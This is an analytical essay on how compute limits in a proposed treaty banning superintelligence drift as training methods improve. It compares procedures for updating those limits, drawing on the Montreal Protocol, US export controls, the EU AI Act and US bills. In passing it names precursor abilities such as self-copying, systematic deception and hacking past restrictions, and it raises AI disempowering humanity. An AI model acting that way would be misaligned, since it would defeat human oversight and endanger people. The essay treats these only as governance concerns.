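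The text leaves two other details unsettled. Scher and colleagues comment that the CTB's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", which could mean that a veto on the first day ends an emergency change. If so, thirty days is only the longest the change can last. The text also doesn't stop the Director-General from imposing the same cut again on day 31. By repeating the cut, a Director-General could keep a limit lowered indefinitely against one government's wishes, and that government would need the other's help to dismiss the Director-General. Neither superpower is likely to sign a treaty that allows this.

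The definition of a cluster creates a further problem because it contains more than one number. Chips count as networked if they share a building, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Better methods for training over slow connections would make the 25-gigabit threshold too high. Article III's emergency clause covers the "size" of clusters, but it is unclear whether that includes the speed of their connections.

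### The list of approved techniques

The AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of approved techniques for monitored runs, could keep the thresholds from becoming outdated so quickly. The draft defines AI methods broadly, including network designs, rules for adjusting parameters, ways of splitting work between chips, and the selection and generation of training data. Covering data is important because Patel and Han traced much of the recent progress to better text.

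If the list contained only the methods in use on signing day, the yearly gain g in monitored runs would fall close to 1, and the training limit would hardly need adjusting. Developers would still get somewhat better at using the permitted methods. An unlisted method in a declared run would also give inspectors evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

Every addition to the list has the same effect on capability as raising the limit. For example, approving a technique that halves the compute needed is equivalent to moving the limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Article IV sets no test for approving techniques and doesn't link the list to the limits. A simple fix would be to require the CTB to estimate how much compute each approved technique saves and propose cutting the limit by the same proportion. Otherwise, many approvals that each seem harmless could together undo the ban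 without anyone voting to change the limit.

Much also depends on how specific the entries are. An entry for "data filtering" would allow any filter, including one much better than those the CTB had in mind, but listing each filter separately would create a lot of paperwork from which the CTB would learn little. Inspectors see the training code and data, so they could probably manage with fairly general entries if developers also had to report anything that works unexpectedly well.

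### Slowing the drift by restricting research

Article VIII tries to reduce g everywhere, including in places where inspectors never look. It restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- methods for training across scattered sites or for getting round the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
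- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The CTB's Research Controls division answers researchers' questions about which work is prohibited and which is controlled, and it can revise these categories as conditions change, subject to Article III.

The limit that holds capability constant would take much longer to reach the monitoring threshold if g were lower. It takes 4.2 years at a threefold yearly gain, but would take about 11 years at 1.5 and about 25 at 1.2. Nobody knows which rate is realistic, but a Council that took a year to reach each decision could keep up at either of the slower rates.

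Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that lowering the limits can't work on its own for long, because the clusters that need monitoring shrink along with the compute limit. At a threefold yearly gain, the cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two in two years. MIRI's summary puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an ordinary home computer would reach the limit about 3.5 to 4.6 years after signing. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor home computers.

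Even a well-designed advisory body, if it only recommends lower thresholds, will eventually recommend one that governments can enforce only by inspecting people's homes. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need so little compute that no compute limit would help.

One serious objection to Article VIII is that it requires surveillance of scientists. Besides the interviews, the draft's next article has officials track where researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people at a private company in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards. Their comparison is a bit convenient, since it sets their treaty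 against having no treaty. A critic could prefer a treaty that limits compute and leaves research alone, and the home-computer argument answers that critic better.

Another objection concerns free speech. The draft's closest precedent is the American "born secret" rule, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone creates it, even a private citizen. US courts never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot. Machine learning would be harder to keep secret because so many people outside government already know it. Scher and colleagues cite one popular online course that roughly 4.8 million people have taken.

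They also mention that the United States used arms export rules to hold back private work on encryption until 1996. They say such examples show that governments can adopt these controls, but not that the controls will work.

The restrictions would also be hard to verify. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. They argue that cutting off funding and publication would discourage most researchers, who want a lawful career, and that scientists sometimes restrain themselves, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference when they agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. This seems plausible for most researchers, but less so for those in a government laboratory, where the state pays the salaries and nobody expects to publish.

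Words like "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a wide grey area, so the power to interpret Article VIII may matter more than the power to amend it. For example, a student who finds a way to train small models 20% faster would want to know whether she has broken the law. The Research Controls division is supposed to tell her, and its answers would gradually become the definition used in practice.

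### Other treaty proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023, also centres on a ban above an agreed amount of computation. It leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. That would make the treaty quicker to sign, but the history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests it is risky. Once the cap is in force, a state that prefers a high limit has a strong incentive to prolong talks on the agency that would lower it.

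The review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten ends by proposing a conditional AI safety treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. An outdated threshold does less damage here than in the MIRI draft, because crossing it only triggers an audit, and the institutes then decide whether to pause development. The threshold still has to be low enough to cover the dangerous models.

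A purer version of the idea would replace the numerical threshold with a panel of experts, who would monitor the field and declare when AI had reached a dangerous level. The ban would begin only after that declaration, and governments would give up nothing until then. The panel could consider what a compute count misses, such as long reasoning and distillation.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting because dangerous abilities are so hard to predict, and because delay would let chips spread to more places and give states time to build secret facilities. The panel's members would also face enormous pressure, since a single declaration would shut down an industry, and they would probably wait for indisputable evidence. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board didn't recommend listing the Novichok agents until an attacker had used one. It makes more sense to use an expert declaration to tighten a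 limit that already applies than to start the ban.

### Thresholds already in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold does not ban such models, but their providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then meet extra duties, such as testing the models for serious risks and reporting incidents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception.

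Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the legislators gave it in advance. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

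Under the Act, a change takes effect unless one of the legislators objects, whereas under the MIRI draft an emergency cut would end if no one acted. The legislators granted the power to make changes for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal. The work before the three-month objection period is likely to be the slow part, since the Act sets no deadline for starting it.

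The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, without changing the threshold, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It weighs factors such as the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The panel also advises on classification, but the Commission decides.

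This power covers cases that no compute threshold can catch. If a developer distils a strong model into one that needed only 10^24 FLOP, the Commission can bring that model under the rules without changing the threshold for everyone else. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly pairs lists with a purpose rule. But the Commission's power applies only to models that already exist, so it would come too late for a ban.

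California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model. The MIRI draft leaves open whether such later training counts. SB 53's heavier duties, mainly publishing safety plans, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

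SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and recommend updates, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both are also good tests for a treaty threshold. The department reports to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definitions. California statutes normally take effect the January after they pass, so even if the Legislature acted promptly on the first report, the new definitions would probably not apply until 2028.

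A yearly duty to report is still worth copying, because it means someone has to look at the threshold even if no government asks. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent duty for its schedules of listed chemicals, and this gap helped keep the Novichok agents off them for years.

### Bills before the US Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to the MIRI draft's aims. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and it would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). It has not become law.

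The bill defines superintelligence by ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives two alternative tests. A system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test also covers a system that could "easily" be modified to reach that level, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by leaving out the last round of fine-tuning.

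According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill also outlaws any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both, so Reason concludes that the bill would ban AI already in use.

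That reading seems right given the sponsors' own description, but it shows only that the bill is broad, not that the breadth is a mistake. People who think current systems are already too close to being dangerous might want a bill this broad. The wording is a bigger concern for a drafter. A list of abilities doesn't become outdated when training takes less compute, because a model with a banned ability is illegal however little compute it took. But someone has to decide what "greatly accelerate" means. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A technical body could publish a test for whether a doubling counts as "greatly". A jury would find that much harder to decide, and the bill's penalties run to 20 years in prison, including for reckless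 violations.

Sanders and Casar would give the new department an advisory board of AI experts. According to their summary, the board would provide independent scientific and technical advice, while the department would monitor models and enforce the ban. The six traits are in the statute, so changing them would take another act of Congress unless the final text delegates that power. The bill also pauses advanced AI development until the department has rules and a review process, which would give its officials substantial influence over what may resume and when.

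Three other bills would regulate frontier AI without banning it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December 2026, when all were still proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checking. Under a licence system like this, the definition of an advanced model decides only who has to apply, so the standard for approval can tighten from one model to the next without a new threshold. The weakness is that a model outside the definition never reaches the regulator.

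The FRONTIER Act originally sorted developers by size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version of July 2026, which had tiers of duties such as independent audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original cosponsors, has since proposed a revision, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Size is easy to check, and a size threshold doesn't need updating every time someone improves an algorithm. But size is a poor guide to danger when efficiency is rising quickly, because a small company can then train models that only a large one could have trained a few years earlier.

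The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest in letting a technical agency control the thresholds. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop a model. Training compute would presumably count as an input, so CAISI could impose something like a compute cap and revise it later without going back to Congress. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated research.

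A limit on growth doesn't go out of date as a fixed number does, because it applies to each year's change. But it depends entirely on how growth is measured, including which test is used. It would also start late. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, if efficiency tripled each year, developers would need about a fifth of the compute for the same result.

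## Ways to change a limit faster, and what each costs

A compute limit weakens as algorithms become more efficient while governments discuss changing it, so one way to compare decision rules is by how far the limit drifts before a change takes effect. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and the change takes t years, the limit drifts by a factor of g^t. If efficiency triples each year, the limit would drift by a factor of about 6 in the 600 days from the Novichok proposal to its entry into force, and by about 12 in the 826 days from the Salisbury attack to the same date.

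The drift figures below are calculations from each procedure's dates, not findings by the bodies that run them.

| Decision rule | Delay | Drift at g = 3 | Drift at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, then consensus | No upper limit; three years as an example | 27 | 216 |
| Adoption unless a state objects, with no objection | 360 days (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| The same rule after an objection | 600 days (Novichok agents) | 6.1 | 19 |
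| Binding majority vote | About 14 months (Montreal Protocol, 1995) | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Temporary power for a technical body | Same day | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic cut every quarter | Three months | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Three years is roughly how long governments took to act after the OPCW's board had finished its work on aerosolised fentanyl.

Except for the automatic cut, the rules start only when somebody makes a proposal or decides to act. In the Novichok case, 226 days passed before any state did. The table also assumes steady drift, but a new method as good as the transformer would add a factor of 7.2 at once.

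### Consensus, and who gains from delay

When a change needs everyone's agreement, any state that benefits from the old limit can keep it in place. Under a cap on compute, the country with the best training methods gets the most out of each permitted operation, so it gains most from an outdated cap. It could delay a change without admitting this by asking for another year of measurements, and the request would sound reasonable because different tests give different values of g.

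The UN climate talks show how long such a default can last. The Energy Mix reports that oil-producing countries such as Saudi Arabia have kept delegates from voting on contentious issues, which in practice gives every country a veto. The draft rules of procedure included a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* calls that provision unremarkable by UN standards, and the ozone treaties were among the models for the draft. But governments never adopted the rules, and according to Grist, the issue is now the oldest unresolved item on the agenda.

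Consensus has benefits, such as making states more likely to obey decisions they helped to shape. Grist argues that these benefits come from trying to reach agreement, and under most UN treaties that allow votes, states are supposed to try for agreement first.

### Adoption unless a state objects

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure, once the Executive Council has recommended a change, states that don't object are treated as consenting. Indifferent states therefore can't hold up a change by failing to respond, and a state that wants to block it has to object openly. Scher and colleagues note that their draft could borrow the convention's separate track for technical changes.

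The periods in that procedure are long for AI. If the parties allowed 30 days for a recommendation, 30 for objections and 120 for owners to move their chips, a change would take 180 days, and the drift would be about 1.7 times instead of 3 times.

A single objection moves a proposal to a slower procedure, and a state that benefits from the old limit will probably object. After an objection, the Novichok proposal waited more than seven months for the next conference. A treaty could require a written vote within 30 days of an objection, but that would help only if the result could bind the objecting state.

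### Binding majorities under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets a majority tighten limits for every member through a procedure called adjustment.

The process begins with experts. Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The rest is in UNEP's *Article 2*, the current text as the UN Environment Programme publishes it:

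1. The secretariat sends out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment. It must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after the official notice of it.

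On 7 December 1995, a meeting in Vienna used this procedure to tighten the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as a less harmful substitute for older chemicals. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that the central change lowered a figure in the cap's formula from 3.1 to 2.8. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the change took effect on 5 August 1996, 242 days after the meeting. About 60 of those days passed before the notice went out, although the treaty calls for it to be sent "forthwith".

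That delay wasn't unusual. The first adjustments, adopted in London in June 1990, took 251 days to enter into force, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The next set, adopted in November 1992, took about ten months, according to the dates in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

Adding the six months' advance notice to the 1995 figure gives the 14 months in the table. Since the parties meet once a year, a finding that just missed the deadline for proposals could wait about 26 months. With a threefold gain each year, the drift would be about 11 times in that period and 81 times over the four-year assessment cycle. An AI treaty that copied this procedure would need yearly measurements and votes between meetings. It would also need much bigger changes, since a compute limit would have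 to fall by two-thirds every year, whereas the Vienna meeting cut one figure by about a tenth.

In 1987, the required two-thirds majority had to include states that accounted for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced that test with separate majorities of developing and other countries. An AI treaty would face a similar choice. Counting votes by chip capacity would give the United States great weight, while requiring separate majorities of chip-rich and chip-poor countries would give each group a veto. Neither rule would help under the MIRI draft as written, because its Executive Council starts with two members, and both would have to agree to form a majority.

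The parties seem to avoid voting. SilverLining's *The Montreal Protocol's Quiet Power (And What It Could Do Next)* describes the protocol as operating by unanimous consensus. The voting rule may still matter, because a state that knows it could lose a vote has a reason to bargain. The record can't show how much this has mattered.

A majority can adjust the limits on chemicals already in the Montreal Protocol's annexes, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which states have to ratify (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). The 1987 text allowed a two-thirds vote to add one, but the London Amendment removed that power. In an AI treaty, lowering the 10^24 FLOP limit would be an adjustment, but starting to count inference compute would resemble adding a chemical. The parties would do well to write the treaty so that a majority can also adjust the counting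 rules and the definition of a chip cluster.

### Keeping outvoted states in the treaty

A state that loses a vote may decide to leave, but the Montreal Protocol discourages this. Members must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the London Amendment created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of developing countries that comply. Those countries also got ten more years to meet the limits.

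For some measures, the protocol avoids the problem by letting states opt out. For example, its lists of products that members may not import from non-members bind only the members that haven't objected. Opt-outs would work poorly for a compute limit, because a country that opted out could train a model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

The MIRI draft relies more on threats. A state that withdraws must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains exposed to sabotage, or military action as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. These threats might keep a small country in the treaty, but they would hardly keep the United States or China in, and nobody has proposed a penalty that would. Outvoting either of them on a limit it considered vital could therefore end the treaty, which makes the draft's vetoes for those two governments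 more sensible than the drift test alone suggests.

### US limits on computer exports

For years the US President could change a computing threshold without anyone else's agreement. Companies needed a licence to export computers faster than the threshold to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a review by the US Congress's audit office, counts seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. The limit for civilian buyers in those countries rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in January 2002.

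This limit moved in the opposite direction from an AI ban's. It rose because fast computers were becoming ordinary products, whereas a training limit has to fall because each operation achieves more. The difficulty of keeping up was much the same. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already linked easily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit set that August was therefore out of date from the first day, since a country that couldn't buy one fast machine could connect many slow ones. (Running such a cluster was harder than building it, because without a vendor's software the operators had to do a lot by hand.)

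Raising the MTOPS limit couldn't solve the problem of clusters, because the rule covered single machines. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was outdated. A technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department examined three alternatives, but none dealt with clusters. By 2002 the department was pointing out that replacing the measure would require a change in the law. A president could more than double the limit in a single announcement but couldn't change the measure. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if its main text set the limit in training FLOP, its technical body could change only the figure, and capability came increasingly from inference or distillation.

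The increases also show that a fast procedure may end up serving industry. The last one began with a letter from a computer industry coalition in August 2001, about five months before the President announced it. The official justification named ten companies as sources of machines near the new limit in early 2002, but GAO contacted them and found that only one was making such a machine. Defence officials told GAO that the administration had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what it thought it could control, rather than on the computers' military uses. The law required the President to report on those uses and their effect on national security, but seven months after he announced the increase, GAO reported that he had not done this adequately.

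The State Department replied that export controls on fast computers no longer worked, because countries could link smaller ones into clusters. A Defence Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that clusters were less capable than a single powerful machine. If the State Department was right, raising the limit did little harm, but the government raised it before settling the disagreement.

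Other exporting countries coordinated their limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that decides by consensus. Their limit was still 28,000 MTOPS when the American one reached 190,000, which gave American exporters an advantage. The Montreal Protocol prevents this kind of split by letting members set limits stricter than the common ones but not looser.

### Letting a technical body act first

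A technical body that can act alone does best on the drift test and is the only option in the table that can respond at once to a jump. The thirty-day power in the MIRI draft is an example. Given the American experience, it would be wise to state explicitly that such a power can only tighten a limit, so that no company has a reason to lobby the Director-General for a sudden increase.

The body may also tighten a limit too far. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit. Suppose the CTB thinks a new method has cut training compute by a factor of 5, but the true factor is 1.25. The new limit would then be four times too strict. A hospital group about to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to stop, even though the run was safe.

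One way to limit the harm is to let runs continue if inspectors have already approved them. The inspectors have seen the code, so they can tell whether it contains the new method. The cut would then apply to new runs and to small clusters that nobody inspects, where a leaked method would do the most damage.

An unnecessary cut to a limit delays developers by months, but the harm from a late one can be permanent, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public. This is a good argument for acting first and checking afterwards. But it weakens with each false alarm, because governments that have stopped useful work for nothing will be slower to approve the next cut.

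### A limit that falls on a timetable

The parties could also agree at the start that the limit will fall on fixed dates unless they vote to stop it. A limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year would drop by about 24% each quarter, to 7.6 × 10^23 after three months, 5.8 × 10^23 after six and 3.3 × 10^23 after a year.

The Montreal Protocol began with a timetable of this sort. In its 1987 wording, UNEP's *Article 2* required members to cut their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals to 80% of the 1986 level from July 1993, and to 50% from July 1998. The second cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. They had to consider the expert assessments when deciding. In 1990 the parties replaced the schedule with a faster one, so this voting rule was never tested.

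A timetable reverses who gains from inaction. A state that wants a loose limit only has to withhold its agreement under consensus, but under a timetable it has to persuade others to stop the next cut. Scher and colleagues say their consensus rule makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". This is true of the written number, but at a threefold annual gain, an unchanged number becomes three times looser every year without anyone proposing it. If the number fell automatically, the same consensus rule would protect the strictness Scher and colleagues want, because the United States and China would both have to agree to stop a cut.

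A timetable agreed in advance also helps with consent, since states would accept every future number when they signed. A government that expected to gain from a loose limit would still push for a slower timetable or an easier vote to stop it, but it would do so while it had other things to gain from the negotiations.

The main drawback of a timetable is that it does not adjust to evidence. This table shows the error if the parties set the limit to fall threefold each year and the real gain is different.

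| Real yearly gain | Error after one year | Error after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 times too strict | 8 times too strict |
| 2 | 1.5 times too strict | 3.4 times too strict |
| 3 | None | None |
| 6 | 2 times too loose | 8 times too loose |
| 9 | 3 times too loose | 27 times too loose |

The case in the top row is a serious possibility, because the MIRI draft's restrictions on research are meant to reduce the gain. If they worked, the timetable would keep tightening the limit to offset progress that had stopped, which would burden lawful developers. To prevent this, the parties could have the CTB measure the gain every year and correct the next four cuts within an agreed range, such as a factor of 1.5 to 6 a year. A correction outside that range would need a vote.

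Even at a sixfold gain each year, the timetable is much better than a fixed limit, which would be 216 times too loose after three years. The timetable can't respond to a sudden jump, so it would have to be combined with an emergency power.

A yearly reduction would be more practical for the 16-chip allowance than a quarterly one, which would require owners of small clusters to move chips to monitored sites every few months. The quarterly timetable also needs an end point, because within about five years it would lower limits far enough to cover ordinary home computers.

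### Getting a new number into national law

Companies answer to national law, so a quick change to a treaty limit may not bind them immediately. One example is a US case about the Montreal Protocol, whose parties meet every year to approve exemptions for critical uses of methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide. An environmental group argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency's exemption rule violated the parties' decisions. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge that August.

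The court thought that treating those decisions as enforceable law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body. Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006) quotes the passage. According to the summary in ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), side agreements reached after ratification are therefore a matter for international negotiation, not federal courts.

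The case concerned exemptions rather than adjustments, but AI limits would face a similar problem. If the CTB cut the limit to 3 × 10^23 FLOP while an American statute still said 10^24, a company could train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and argue that it had broken no American law, even though the training put the United States in breach of the treaty.

Congress could avoid most of this by telling a US agency to adopt each new limit by regulation within a short deadline. Agencies can move quickly when the law lets them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) made one of the computer export increases a final rule in the same month it was announced. If the limits follow a timetable, Congress could write all the scheduled numbers into the original statute, so no international body would be making American law. Emergency cuts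 are harder because Congress can't write them in advance. The agency would need its own power to impose a temporary limit, which would probably face a court challenge.

### Whether the general ban can cover the gap

While a limit is out of date, the treaty's general ban still applies. Article I of the MIRI draft forbids developing superintelligence by any means, as well as activities that "materially advance" towards it. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers poisons missing from its schedules. But governments could accuse Russia of using unlisted poisons against Alexei Navalny because there were laboratory samples and an attack to explain. Waiting for that kind of evidence with superintelligence could be fatal.

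A lawyer made this objection in September 2025, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Some proposals define the banned AI as any that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a rule defined by an outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it".

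The lawyer wants precise thresholds for the precursors to disaster, and liability regardless of intent. Nuclear agreements use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. For AI, the essay suggests abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people, though only as illustrations. It warns that company lawyers would look for ways to comply with a compute limit while defeating its purpose.

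TsviBT, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asked whether vague definitions are really such a problem, since the law uses them all the time. The lawyer answers that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. That reply is strong if the vague definition has to work alone, but weaker against a treaty that sets numerical limits and uses a vague definition only to cover what they miss.

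The MIRI draft is of this second kind. Its definition covers an AI that *could* destroy humanity, so in principle the ban applies before any harm occurs. But a violation would be hard to prove when the general ban is needed, for a dangerous run below an outdated limit, because the draft's presumption that a developer is pursuing superintelligence applies only above the limits.

The parties could extend the presumption to any model that passes certain CTB tests, such as carrying out AI research without help, however little compute its training took. They could also extend it to suspicious conduct, such as splitting one large run into several small ones or using a method that isn't on the approved list. This would give the lawyer the clear early thresholds the essay asks for, and the tests could change without an amendment to the ban.

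This kind of test happens after training, so at best it lets inspectors lock up a dangerous model before anyone copies or uses it. Someone also has to bring the model to the CTB. Inspectors would do that above the monitoring threshold, but below it nobody has to submit anything, and the general ban would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence. An outdated monitoring threshold is therefore the hardest problem for a general ban to make up for, and the parties have the most reason to give that threshold the fastest procedure.
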